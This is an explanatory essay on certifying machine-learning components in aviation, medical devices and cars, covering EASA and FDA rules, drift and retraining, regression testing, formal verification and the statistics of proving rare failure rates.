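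EASA therefore requires the company to decide in advance how much the two versions may differ, and to repeat the performance, stability and robustness tests on the converted model. *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation* (2025) proposes a definition of when the conversion preserves the trained model's behaviour. The hardware can also be a problem. EASA notes that its existing guidance doesn't account for graphics processors, the chips most developers use for neural networks, because their timing can be hard to predict.

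The company keeps the frozen model, the three data sets and the tools that processed them under version control, so an investigator can reconstruct how it produced the model that was on a particular aircraft. Freezing the model does not address drift, which the next section covers.

### Low sun on a wet runway

Before finishing, the company must confirm that its tests were complete. For accuracy, EASA asks for results covering all pairs of conditions. The example has 238 such pairs of bands, compared with 3,600 full combinations.

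Suppose the detector fails when the runway is wet, the sun is low and the aircraft is flying towards it, because the reflection hides the markings. The company could test these four situations:

- wet runway, low sun behind
- wet runway, high sun ahead
- dry runway, low sun ahead
- dry runway, high sun behind

Together, the tests include every pairing of wet or dry, low or high, and ahead or behind, but none includes the glare. EASA also wants the test data to cover the whole envelope, but it expects developers to judge completeness case by case, relying largely on expert opinion.

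Including the glare in the test set might not be enough either. Suppose it occurs in 1 image in 500 and the model misses the runway in 40% of those. A test set of 10,000 images that reflects normal traffic would have 20 with glare, and the model would miss the runway in 8 of them. With another 10 misses elsewhere, it would still score 99.82% and pass. In service, the glare misses would occur close together, so a pilot could lose the outline for most of an approach.

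The company can fix this by requiring 99.5% in each important condition separately. It would need about 600 independent images without a miss to show that for glare with 95% confidence. It could also narrow the envelope by switching the system off when the sun is low and ahead. Both remedies depend on somebody having thought of the condition. If nobody listed the sun's direction, the gap would remain even if every cell were full of images.

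### How far regulators go

Aviation authorities assign each component a design assurance level according to the worst thing its failure could cause. A higher level requires more work from the developer. The table shows which learned models EASA would accept at first under Issue 02.

| Level | Typical worst effect of a failure | Target rate per flight hour | Supervised models | Unsupervised models |
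|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Loss of the aircraft | Below 10⁻⁹ | No | No |
| B | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | Below 10⁻⁷ | No | No |
| C | Much higher workload for the crew, possible injuries | Below 10⁻⁵ | Yes | No |
| D | Slightly higher workload | Below 10⁻³ | Yes | Yes |

Supervised models, such as the runway detector, learn from labelled examples. Unsupervised models find patterns in unlabelled data, which makes it harder to state a limit on the generalisation gap. EASA excludes levels A and B because there is little experience with its guidance in service, and because nobody has yet settled what evidence would be enough for some objectives at those levels. EASA also will not accept models that keep learning in service.

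EASA has published two proposals since then. NPA 2025-07, from November 2025, contains detailed specifications drafted in response to the EU's AI Act. Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper followed in June 2026. According to EASA (2026), it extends the paper to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, and to systems that operate with the human remote or absent. EASA's announcements of the two documents mention neither a change to the exclusion of levels A and B nor a way to approve a model that learns in service.

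Issue 03 could still move the boundary. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog summary of its opening chapters, describes a reduction of one assurance level for AI that demonstrably makes operations safer overall, except for the most catastrophic failures. If EASA allowed this for a level B function, it would drop to level C, where Issue 02 already accepts supervised models.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has started with individual projects instead of general guidance. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, describes a small neural network from Collins Aerospace, Cofer's employer, that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot. The FAA and Collins agreed on what evidence would satisfy the rules at level D. The FAA also distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed after deployment, from "learning" AI,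 and its first approvals will cover only the "learned" kind.

Besides being low-risk, the Collins network was a good first case because engineers can presumably find the right answer for any input by running the algorithm it replaces, an ordinary one that needs a lot of computing power. The runway company has no such algorithm, so it has to pay people to label images.

These limits exclude most of the uses that make learned models attractive. A camera system that landed an airliner in fog by itself would normally need level A. The outline on the pilot's display might qualify for level C or D, as long as the pilot can see the real runway and notice an error.

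### The standards behind the process

The FAA and EASA are helping to write a common standard, known as ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. *Open-source Stand-Alone Versatile Tensor Accelerator* (2025) reports that regulators are likely to accept following the standard as a way to comply with future rules. According to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), the draft covers supervised models that do not adapt in service, up to level C, but not information security or human factors. Members submitted about 1,800 comments on the first American ballot, and the committee was aiming to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* still lists the standard as a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026.

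Carmakers already have ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, which extends existing vehicle safety standards to AI components. It calls for an argument, supported by evidence, that the component is safe enough. A PAS, or publicly available specification, is a provisional document that ISO can issue before members agree on a full standard.

For industry in general, the starting point is TR 5469, the technical report on functional safety quoted in earlier sections (ISO/IEC, *Artificial intelligence*, 2024). It distinguishes three uses of AI. A model may carry out part of a safety function, as a pedestrian detector does when it triggers the brakes. It may control equipment that a conventional safety function protects, such as the furnace with a separate trip. Or engineers may use AI to develop a safety function, for instance to suggest test cases for the furnace logic. Only the first use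 requires the kind of evidence this section describes for a model in service. In the third, an engineer may be able to check the output before anyone relies on it.

A technical report can't set requirements, so ISO and the IEC are turning this one into TS 22440, the unfinished specification mentioned earlier. Its first part will contain requirements for all three uses, according to DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, and developers are meant to use it with the functional safety standards they already follow. The second part, described in ISO/IEC's *New Work Item Proposal*, will give guidance.

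### A good process can produce a bad model

The strongest objection to this view is that a company can collect its data carefully, document every step and still end up with a model that fails in glare. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) points out that no finite test set can rule this out. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA similarly finds the draft of ED-324 too focused on the development process and not enough on the model that ends up in the aircraft. The FAA wants each applicant to set requirements for measurable properties of that model, such as its expected error and its sensitivity to small changes in the input.

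Supporters can reply that regulators accept ordinary software on much the same basis. Under DO-178C, the main standard for aviation software, developers must produce plans, reviews, traceable requirements and tests, with more of each at higher assurance levels. They do not have to measure a failure rate. Nobody has tested a flight-control program for the billion hours that a target of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour would imply.

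The reply is fair, but the process for ordinary software also produces evidence about the finished program, such as structural coverage, which measures how much of the code the tests have run. If the furnace program has one branch for "flame present" and another for "flame out", a test with the flame burning runs only the first, and the coverage report shows the gap. A neural network has hardly any branches. As Bezzecchi and colleagues note, a single test can reach 100% coverage, so the figure doesn't show whether the tests were adequate. Ordinary software has also been in service for decades, which suggests that its process works, while learning assurance has no comparable record yet.

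SAE International and EUROCAE hold that a deployed model is software, and is "either correct and qualified" or incorrect and not qualified. But a model can count as correct and still make errors. A runway detector that exactly meets its requirement still misses 1 image in 200, which at ten images a second is one miss every 20 seconds on average. The requirement may be reasonable, since the display can easily bridge a single-image gap, but somebody has to show that the rest of the system can tolerate the errors it allows.

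A safety case is the usual place to make that argument. It starts with a claim, such as "the runway display does not mislead pilots in its approved conditions", and divides it into smaller claims until each one rests on evidence. One smaller claim might be that the six listed conditions are the ones that matter, another that the test runways are typical of those in service, and a third that pilots notice when the outline is wrong. A reviewer can challenge each claim separately. The missing glare images would be an objection to the first two, and the company would have to answer it before relying on the 99.82%.

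This makes the weak points easier to find, but it doesn't establish how much evidence is enough. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) observes that EASA sets objectives without prescribing the tools or methods for meeting them. Two companies could therefore follow the same process and present evidence of very different strength. That is probably acceptable at level D, where a failure is a nuisance, but at level A the certifier would need to know much more about the model itself.

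### What a proof can cover

Formal verification could provide some of that knowledge, because it proves a statement about every input in a range instead of testing a sample. The simplest method tracks the highest and lowest value that each part of the network can produce. Suppose one unit calculates 2*x* − *y* and replaces any negative result with zero. If *x* lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and *y* between 0.1 and 0.3, the output lies between 0.5 and 1.1. The method repeats this calculation for every layer. If the lowest possible score for "runway" is still above the highest possible score for "no runway", the network gives the right answer for every input in the range.

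The bounds become looser with each layer, so verification is often inconclusive. A verifier can tighten them by considering negative and positive results for a unit as separate cases. With 300 units, there could be 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10⁹⁰, and most of the research has been on how to avoid checking nearly all of them.

Reluplex, a verifier from 2017, was an early success. Researchers applied it to experimental networks for ACAS Xu, which tells unmanned aircraft how to avoid collisions, and *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* reports that it proved ten properties. Each of those networks had 300 units and about 13,000 parameters. Researchers now try verifiers on much larger networks. The benchmarks for the 2025 international verification competition included VGG-16, an image classifier with about 138 million parameters.

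The statements proved about large image networks are much narrower than those about ACAS Xu. A typical proof shows that the answer for one particular image stays the same if no pixel changes by more than a tiny amount. In 2024, EASA described formal methods as apparently limited to such local evaluations. These are useful for checking stability against sensor noise, but a proof about one image of a dry runway doesn't extend to the same runway in glare, because the reflection changes the pixels by far more than the proof allows.

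The ACAS Xu proofs could cover whole regions of the operating envelope because the inputs were physical quantities such as distance, angle and speed. An engineer can write a rule that starts "if the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching", and the verifier can check it for every combination of numbers that fits that description. Nobody can write an equivalent formula for which combinations of pixels show a runway, so a faster verifier would not make the same kind of proof possible for a vision system. A developer may be able to offer the certifier a proof for a small controller with measured inputs, but the case for a system that relies on a camera still rests mainly on the data and the tests.

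## The case for approving changes in advance and monitoring the model in service

A certifier who approves a frozen model has evidence about only that version. Retraining the model later produces a version nobody has tested, but without retraining it may become less accurate as patients, equipment or traffic change. Supporters of the fourth view, which medical regulators have taken furthest, want the regulator to approve certain future changes, and the tests each must pass, when it approves the original model. The maker can then make those changes without a new application, and monitors the model in service to see whether an update is needed and whether it worked.

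### Drift, retraining and continual learning

Drift can make a frozen model less useful even if it detects problems as well as ever. Suppose a hospital's infection alarm catches 90% of infected patients and wrongly flags 10% of the others. If 10% of patients are infected, half of the alarms are correct, but that share falls to about 16% if the ward starts to admit healthier patients and only 2% are infected. Nurses who get about five false alarms for every real one may stop responding.

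Other kinds of drift, such as a change of scanner, make the model itself less accurate. A new treatment may also change which patients recover. Outside medicine, a pedestrian detector may have been trained on images taken before electric scooters became common, and an electricity demand forecasting model on data from years with few rooftop solar panels.

One remedy is scheduled retraining. The maker trains a new version on recent data, tests it and releases it, perhaps once a year. Between releases the model stays frozen, so people can examine each version before anyone depends on it.

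Continual learning leaves no time for that, so any test of a new version has to be automatic. More frequent updates also give harmful changes more chances to get through. Suppose 1 in 10 updates makes a device worse, and the maker's tests catch 95% of those. A harmful update would get through about once in 200 years with yearly retraining, but nearly twice a year with nightly updates.

Some devices already adjust a few settings to each patient. The Omnipod 5 insulin pump re-estimates the user's daily insulin need at each pod change, about every three days. Engineers can put fixed limits on a number like that and check what the pump does across the whole range, but they can't do the same for a network with a million parameters.

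### What happened to a sepsis alarm

Epic, whose software holds the patient records of many American hospitals, supplied those hospitals with a model to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Wong and colleagues (2021) tested it on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital. At the alert threshold they used, the model flagged 18% of all stays but caught only a third of the patients with sepsis. It gave a patient with sepsis a higher score than one without in 63% of comparisons, whereas Epic had reported figures of 76% to 83%.

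This result, often cited as an example of drift, came from a single period at one hospital, so the model may never have worked well there. A second study by Wong's group did measure change over time. When the pandemic reached 24 American hospitals in 2020, daily sepsis alerts rose by 43% while the number of patients fell by 35%. Some of the extra alerts may have been correct, because hospitals had cancelled routine surgery and the remaining patients were sicker. The Michigan hospital turned its alerts off that April because too many were false alarms. Epic later revised the model and recommended that hospitals train it on their own patients' data before using it.

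There is some evidence that retraining can repair this kind of damage. Subasri and colleagues (2025) replayed the records of 143,049 patients from seven Toronto-area hospitals through a model that predicts deaths. Retraining the model whenever monitoring detected a shift in the data made it more accurate during the pandemic. The study used old records, though, so no doctor acted on the predictions and every outcome was already known.

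### What the FDA approves in advance

Since December 2022, American law has let the maker of a medical device include a predetermined change control plan in its application to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). A later change that follows the approved plan needs no new application. In *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), the FDA asked for a description of the changes, a method for making and testing them, and an assessment of their impact. It still asks for all three in the current version, from August 2025 (FDA, 2025).

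One of the agency's hypothetical examples is an intensive care monitor. A model reads the patient's heart signal, blood pressure and blood oxygen, and sounds an alarm when the patient becomes unstable. The maker wants to retrain the model to reduce false alarms without missing more emergencies.

The description of modifications has to be specific. For example, the maker might state that the new version will raise significantly fewer false alarms, and that the share of emergencies it catches will be no more than 2 percentage points below the original 90%. The maker must also state how often it expects to update the device, whether software or people will install the updates, and whether every hospital will get the same version. The FDA recommends including only a few changes, each of which the maker can test.

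The modification protocol explains how the maker will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release it. It covers what triggers retraining, such as measured drift or a certain amount of new data, and how the maker will keep test data away from the developers. If a new version fails the agreed criteria and the maker cannot resolve the failure, the maker must record it and not release that version.

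The tests must compare each new version with both the original device and the version before it. If the monitor's maker compared each version only with the one before, five updates in a row could each lower the share of emergencies it catches by 2 percentage points, taking it from 90% to 80% without any single update breaking the limit.

In the impact assessment, the maker weighs the benefits and risks of each change, then considers how the changes affect each other and the rest of the device. For example, a new model might need more computing time and delay the alarm, even if its predictions are better.

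The plan's limits are fairly strict. In the FDA's example, the retrained monitor turns out to predict instability before it begins. The maker can't advertise this without a new application, because the plan did not include it. In another example, a maker retrains software that recommends ventilator settings, but has to judge the results against a reference standard other than the one in its protocol. This also requires a new application, even though the plan listed the change. The FDA may treat a device that departs from its plan as adulterated and misbranded, and can have it seized.

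The guidance covers automatic updates, including continual learning. The agency will consider them case by case and suggests that makers limit what an update may change.

### Few devices have a plan

The FDA has authorised about 1,450 devices that use AI, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). In *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans*, Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026) examined the 794 devices authorised from 2023 to 2025 and found such plans for 43 (5.4%). According to Eglovitch's *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (2026), they consider this a possible missed opportunity and conclude that some barriers to using the plans remain unidentified.

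The share may be rising. Shrestha (2026), in *Q2 2026 AI/ML FDA Clearances and De Novos*, found that the records for 12 of 86 authorisations from April to June 2026 (14%) mention a plan. This figure isn't strictly comparable with the earlier one, because Shrestha's consultancy uses its own definition of AI and one of the 12 records refers to a plan the FDA had already cleared.

Shrestha's figures may also explain why some makers don't bother with a plan. The ordinary route to clearance took a median of 170.5 days, but a shorter route for certain changes to a maker's own device took 29. A maker who can use the shorter route saves only about a month by having a plan. The delay matters more for a device that needs the full review. If a new scanner raises a model's error rate from 2% to 4% and hospitals use the model on 1,000 patients a month, waiting six months for a corrected version means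 about 120 extra errors, unless the hospitals stop using the model.

No authorised device appears to retrain a large model continually on its patients' data. In December 2024, Healthcare Dive described the AI devices on the American market as "locked", and in October 2026 *From image biomarkers to treatment decisions* still described most medical AI in use that way. So far, makers have mostly used change control plans for scheduled retraining and for compatibility with new equipment.

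### The rules in Europe, Britain and China

The European Union's AI Act requires a new conformity assessment, the check a high-risk system must pass before sale, whenever someone substantially modifies the system. Under Article 43(4), a change to a system that continues to learn does not count as a substantial modification if the provider specified it at the first assessment and recorded it in the technical documentation. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act does not specify how detailed that record must be.

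Article 43(4) also applies outside medicine, including to safety components in electricity supply and road traffic management. Providers of those components normally carry out the conformity assessment themselves. In those industries, "approved in advance" can therefore mean that a company approved its own plan, a much weaker check than an FDA review.

Medical devices must also satisfy Europe's device law, which has no explicit provision for algorithms that keep learning and requires a new assessment after any significant change (*Data-driven medical devices and the EU MDR* describes the gap). A change that the AI Act allows could therefore still require a new assessment under the device law. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed adding predetermined plans to that law. Freyer, Cobbaert and colleagues (2026) welcome the proposal in *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation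 and its implications*, but argue that it doesn't resolve the conflict between rules written for fixed devices and models designed to change.

Britain's medical regulator, the MHRA, published joint principles for these plans with the FDA and Health Canada in 2023. The principles call for clearly defined changes that the maker can verify, but they are not law. Britain has done more about monitoring. Since June 2025, makers selling devices in Great Britain have had to follow stricter rules on collecting safety data, and they must report serious incidents within 15 days.

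China does not allow a medical device to learn while in use, according to *Understanding AI risks from its characteristics and NMPA regulation perspectives*. A manufacturer may retrain a model on new data without a new submission only if the new version doesn't perform significantly differently from the registered one. But a retrained model can have the same average performance while making errors on different patients.

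### A hundred fewer errors, 120 new ones

Suppose a maker tests an old and a new version of a model on the same 10,000 cases. The old version makes 300 errors and the new one makes 200, but 120 of those 200 are on cases that the old version got right:

| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Old version right** | 9,580 | 120 |
| **Old version wrong** | 220 | 80 |

Accuracy rises from 97% to 98%. The improvement is statistically significant, with a 95% confidence interval of about 64 to 136 fewer errors. But the update introduced 120 new errors while fixing 220, and the change in accuracy reflects only the net reduction of 100. Engineers call the new errors regressions, meaning cases that worked before an update and fail after it.

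Whether the update is safe depends on which cases these are. Suppose 500 of the images come from portable X-ray machines. The old version got 15 of them (3%) wrong. If the new version repeats those errors and adds 100 of its own, it gets 23% wrong. Hospitals tend to use portable machines for patients too ill to move, so the update would harm the sickest patients even though the overall score improved.

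The kind of error also matters. If the 220 corrected errors were false alarms and the 120 new errors are missed strokes, few doctors would want the new version. Users can also overlook regressions. A radiologist who knows that the old version often misread blurred images will double-check those, but has no reason to double-check the kinds of images it always read correctly.

A test for regressions has to run the old and new versions of the model on the same cases and list every case that changes from right to wrong. The maker should set limits beforehand for each important group and each serious kind of error, and may also keep a set of critical cases that no new version is allowed to fail. Somebody should review each regression, because 100 errors with the same cause may point to a fault that the developers can fix.

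Each group also needs enough cases. In a test with only 20 portable images, the model would probably make four or five errors instead of none or one. The maker might notice that increase but would miss a smaller one. As with the runway detector, the maker also needs new test data once developers have used the old set to choose between versions.

### A real update under a plan

Fibresolve, a model that helps doctors diagnose a lung-scarring disease called idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, has gone through such an update. The original version used only CT scans. The new version adds a second network that also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity, and the device falls back to the original when any of these is missing. In *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues (2026) ran both versions on the same 300 patients, 83 of whom had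 the disease. The research team includes staff of IMVARIA, which makes the device.

The new version found 37 of the 83 patients with the disease, compared with 34 for the old one. It correctly cleared 191 of the 217 patients without the disease, compared with 188. The two versions disagreed on 10 patients, so the new one corrected eight errors and introduced two. If neither version were better, a split at least that uneven would happen about one time in nine.

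The plan required only evidence that neither detection nor clearance had worsened by more than 10 percentage points, and the update passed easily. That margin is wide. The old version found 41% of the patients with the disease, so a new version with a true detection rate of only 32% could also have passed in a large enough test.

The fallback is sensible, because 29 of the 300 patients had no lung capacity measurement. But the study can't show whether a plan helps against drift, since the developers trained the new network on the same group of patients as the old one and tested it on patients from the original study, whose records date from 2005 to 2018.

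### Who notices when a model gets worse?

The FDA expects makers to monitor their devices, but outsiders can rarely see how they do it. *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices* examined public summaries for 34 radiology devices with such plans, up to April 2026. None described continuous performance monitoring or a level of drift that would trigger retraining. The full plans may contain both, but they are confidential, so a hospital choosing a device can't check whether they do.

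Congress has asked the FDA to report whether it needs new legal powers to oversee AI devices after they go on sale. According to the Congressional Research Service, some groups want new approaches to monitoring, while others consider the existing powers sufficient. In aviation, *Certification of AI-Based Aviation Systems* (2026) finds that practical guidance for models in service is still vague or leaves the work to developers and operators.

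A review of 691 AI devices, cited by the software company IntuitionLabs, found that makers had recalled 5.8% of them, mostly because of software defects. Lee and colleagues (2025) found recalls for 60 of 950 devices, and about 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. These early recalls suggest that many of the faults were there from the start, which is a reason for better testing before approval. Recalls provide little evidence about drift, because somebody has to notice a problem before the maker can recall the device, and a model that slowly misses more tumours may go unnoticed.

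### Outcomes that arrive late

Monitoring works best when the right answer is known soon after the prediction. A grid operator knows the next day how accurate a demand forecast was. In medicine, confirming a prediction can take much longer. In the Fibresolve study, the median time from first assessment to final diagnosis was 213 days.

Suppose a model assesses 500 patients a month with an error rate of 2%, and a new scanner raises this to 4%. The maker expects 10 errors a month and investigates if there are 17 or more. This rule would raise a false alarm about once every three years and catch the doubled error rate in nearly four out of five months. But if diagnoses take seven months, the first full month of results arrives eight months after the scanner. By then, the model will have assessed 4,000 patients and made 80 extra errors.

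Supporters of monitoring reply that a maker can watch the model's inputs and outputs, which are available immediately. If new images are darker, or the model flags 30% of patients instead of 20%, someone should find out why. These signals can be ambiguous, as with the sepsis alerts in 2020, when both the patients and the model's accuracy may have changed.

Expert reviews can help, but a small random sample isn't enough. If doctors checked 50 cases a month, they would expect to find one error a month before the scanner changed and two a month afterwards. It makes more sense to review a larger batch when the hospital makes a change, ideally before it relies on the new scanner.

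### Learning from data the model has influenced

A model that works well can distort the data used to train its replacement. Suppose 100 patients would become seriously ill without treatment. The model flags 80 of them, and early treatment prevents serious illness in 40 of those. The hospital's records now show 60 patients who became seriously ill, of whom the model flagged 40. It seems to have caught 67% of cases when it caught 80%, and the 40 patients it helped look like false alarms. A new model trained on these records would underestimate the danger of those patients' symptoms.

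Vaid and colleagues (2023) simulated this effect using records of 130,000 intensive care admissions in two American health systems. Retraining a death-prediction model once, after doctors had acted on its predictions, reduced its specificity, the share of survivors it correctly left unflagged, by 9% to 39%. The reduction depended on how effective the simulated treatment was, so real losses could be smaller or larger. Still, the simulation shows that retraining a model on newer data does not always improve it.

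Makers can reduce the problem by recording which patients had an alarm and what treatment followed, or by collecting training data at hospitals that don't use the model. They could also switch the alarm off for a random group of patients, but that would be hard to justify if the alarm saves lives. The Fibresolve developers avoided the problem by reusing data from their original training patients, but this meant the model learned nothing from newer ones. Continual learning makes these measures harder to apply because the model starts learning from its own effects almost immediately. It also gives attackers a chance to insert misleading records, a risk covered in a later section.

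### Changes that nobody planned for

Freyer and colleagues object that a plan can only include changes the maker foresees when applying, and that makers of innovative devices often can't foresee them. For example, a plan written in 2019 might have allowed retraining on more patients of the same kind, but probably not on patients with COVID-19, a disease no doctor had seen.

However, a maker can plan a response to a problem without foreseeing its cause. The plan could require the hospital to switch the alarm off, or restrict it to certain wards, whenever the alarm flags twice as many patients as usual. The Michigan hospital could turn off its sepsis alerts because doctors and nurses could still look for sepsis themselves. The approach is less convincing if the model is a system's only controller.

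The same objection applies more strongly to open-ended learning. The regulator has little to approve unless the maker can describe and test every permitted change, and a device limited to such changes is closer to one with adjustable settings than to one that learns freely. For now, advance approval seems to suit scheduled retraining much better than continual learning.

### Releasing an update in stages

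Staged release limits the harm from a bad update. The maker first runs the new version alongside the old one without showing the new version's answers to anyone. In the example with 10,000 cases, the two versions would disagree on 340. If the question has only two possible answers, one version is right and the other wrong whenever they disagree, so experts can find every regression by reviewing those 340 cases, or 3.4% of the total. They won't find the 80 cases that both versions get wrong.

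The maker can then release the update to one of 100 hospitals, then to 10, and finally to the rest. Even a serious fault will affect few patients at first, but the first hospital may not have the equipment or patients that would reveal it. For example, a hospital with no portable X-ray machines won't encounter most of the 120 regressions.

The previous version should remain available in case the new one does worse than expected. The FDA asks makers whether they have criteria and a plan for going back. Software can do this automatically if the maker has set a clear trigger, such as false alarms rising above 5% of patients. But going back helps only if the old version still works. If the maker replaced it because a new scanner had made it inaccurate, going back restores the original problem. A device that learns every night also needs a fixed version to return to, because yesterday's version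 may already have the fault.

These measures work best as part of a safety case that the maker keeps up to date. The safety case for the intensive care monitor might claim that the monitor raises false alarms for fewer than 5% of patients, that the patients in its test set resemble those it now monitors, and that no update has made it worse for any important group. The maker can check the first claim with a monthly count, the second by comparing recent patients with the test set, and the third with the regression test. If the monitor raises false alarms for 7% of patients one month, the maker has to correct it or stop making the claim. UL 4600, an American safety standard for self-driving vehicles and similar products, takes this approach and calls the measurements safety performance indicators.

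As with the furnace's logs, a monthly count works for frequent errors but not for very rare dangerous failures. After each update, it is also unclear whether the earlier years of service are still evidence that the model is safe.

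## Can tests or a service record show that dangerous failures are rare enough?

Each safety integrity level (SIL) limits how often a system may fail dangerously, and the most direct way to check this is to run the system and count the dangerous failures. For the stricter levels, a test of any practical length will probably record none, and how much that proves depends on how long the test ran.

### The rule of three

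Suppose dangerous failures occur independently of each other at a constant rate of *p* per hour. The chance of running for *T* hours without one is e^(−*pT*). For 95% confidence, the tester chooses *T* so that a system with rate *p* would have only a 5% chance of a clean run:

e^(−*pT*) = 0.05, so *T* = ln(20)/*p* ≈ 3/*p*

Statisticians call this the rule of three.

| Rate to rule out, per hour | Where it applies | Hours without failure | One machine running nonstop |
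|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ | Upper limit of SIL 1 | 300,000 | 34 years |
| 10⁻⁶ | Upper limit of SIL 2 | 3 million | 342 years |
| 10⁻⁸ | Upper limit of SIL 4 | 300 million | 34,200 years |
| 10⁻⁹ | Catastrophic failures in aviation | 3 billion | 342,000 years |

Several machines can accumulate the hours together, but 1,000 airliners that each fly 3,000 hours a year would still need 1,000 years to accumulate the hours in the last row. If one failure occurs, the required total rises from 3/*p* to about 4.7/*p*.

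The test also often rejects systems that meet the target. A system that fails at half the permitted rate has only a 22% chance of running for 3/*p* hours without a failure. Even a system that fails at a tenth of the permitted rate will not pass the test about a quarter of the time.

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) explain in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* that 95% confidence describes the test. If the system's failure rate had been worse than the target, it would have been unlikely to get through the test without a failure. The probability that the system meets its target also depends on what engineers knew beforehand, so passing doesn't mean that this probability is 95%.

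According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for software at SIL 4, but also states that such tests can hardly demonstrate very high reliability.

### Two papers from 1993

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA engineers Butler and Finelli looked for ways around this arithmetic and found none for software that controls something in real time. They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would take an average of 114 years to appear.

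Fixing bugs as they appear could take far too long to reach the target, even if the program kept improving at the same rate. In an earlier experiment, the chance that a program failed on a given input fell from 98% to 0.08% as programmers removed its first six bugs. Butler and Finelli calculated that, if the trend continued, the program would reach the target after 23 bugs were removed. But the later bugs would cause failures so rarely that finding the 23rd alone would take 340,000 years.

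Another shortcut is redundancy. Suppose three teams write the same program separately, each version fails once in a million runs, and the majority decides. If the versions fail independently, two of them fail together about three times in a trillion runs, or about 10⁻⁸ times per hour at one run per second. Without independence, the rate could be as high as about 10⁻² per hour.

Showing that two versions of a system fail independently is as hard as showing that a system is reliable. If two versions fail together once in 10 million hours, a century of testing will most likely show no joint failure. In the best-known experiment on the subject, researchers ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more joint failures than they would expect if the versions failed independently. Models trained on the same data may not fail independently either.

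Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), they recalled examining tests, bug-fixing trends, redundancy and good engineering practice, and finding that each kind of evidence had limits. Combining them supported stronger claims, but these could still fall several orders of magnitude short of what some systems required.

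They never proposed a single numerical limit for all software, although others often credited them with one. They also objected to engineers who argued for certifying by process alone because 10⁻⁹ can't be measured. They pointed out that users of IEC 61508 had not agreed on what reliability a developer could claim after following the practices for a given SIL. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to get a reliability figure from learning assurance.

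Littlewood and Strigini preferred to treat good practice as evidence that a program might contain no faults. This works for the furnace's trip logic, which an engineer can test completely, but not for a pedestrian detector, which everyone involved expects to make some errors.

### What earlier evidence adds

Bayesian statistics combines test results with what engineers knew beforehand. The usual method requires a complete curve showing how likely each possible failure rate was before the test. Few engineers could justify such a curve, yet its shape largely determines the answer when a test produces few or no failures.

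Conservative Bayesian inference requires engineers to specify less. In the version that Zhao and colleagues developed for automated vehicles, engineers state the lowest physically plausible failure rate and how confident they are that the system has met a design goal. Of all the probability curves for the failure rate that fit both statements, the method uses the one that gives the least confidence in the system.

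Suppose the target is *p* = 10⁻⁶ failures per hour. Before the test, engineers have a confidence *θ* that they have met a stricter goal of *ε* = 10⁻⁷. After *n* hours without a failure, the worst curve puts probability *θ* at exactly *ε* and the rest just above *p*, where a bad system is hardest to expose. Reaching 95% confidence then takes

*n* = ln[19(1 − *θ*)/*θ*] / (*p* − *ε*)

| Confidence before the test | Failure-free hours needed |
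|---|---|
| 50% | 3.3 million |
| 80% | 1.7 million |
| 90% | 0.8 million |

Good earlier evidence can shorten the test considerably from the 3 million hours given by the rule of three. But if both the target and the goal are a thousand times stricter, every figure in the table becomes a thousand times larger. At 10⁻⁹, engineers who start out 90% confident still need about 95,000 years of operation.

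One failure can undo the advantage. If the lowest plausible failure rate is 10⁻⁹, engineers who were 80% confident before the failure need about 8.5 million hours in total after it, compared with 4.7 million by the classical method. Under the worst curve, a good system would be almost perfect, so even one failure is strong evidence that the system isn't good.

The method is most useful where part of the system is simple enough to verify. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing the earlier confidence on subsystems that may not need machine learning, such as one that brings a car to a safe stop. A runtime monitor could therefore shorten the road test as well as prevent crashes. Its designers would still have to justify the 80% or 90%, for example by showing how often similar subsystems turned out to be free of safety faults.

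### A fleet compared with people

At least for cars, people who would judge a system by its results can reasonably argue that it should be compared with the drivers it replaces. American roads have roughly 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles. At an average of 20 miles per hour, that is about 2 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, 200 times the aviation target of one in a billion hours. A large fleet can quickly drive enough hours to be compared with the human rate. Waiting for better proof may also lead to more deaths. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities, cites a modelling study in which introducing cars slightly safer than people prevented more harm than waiting years for much safer ones.

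In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, applied the rule of three to road deaths. They estimated that automated cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they were no deadlier than human drivers. A test fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

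Waymo's cars have now driven nearly that far. The company reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, with 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance.

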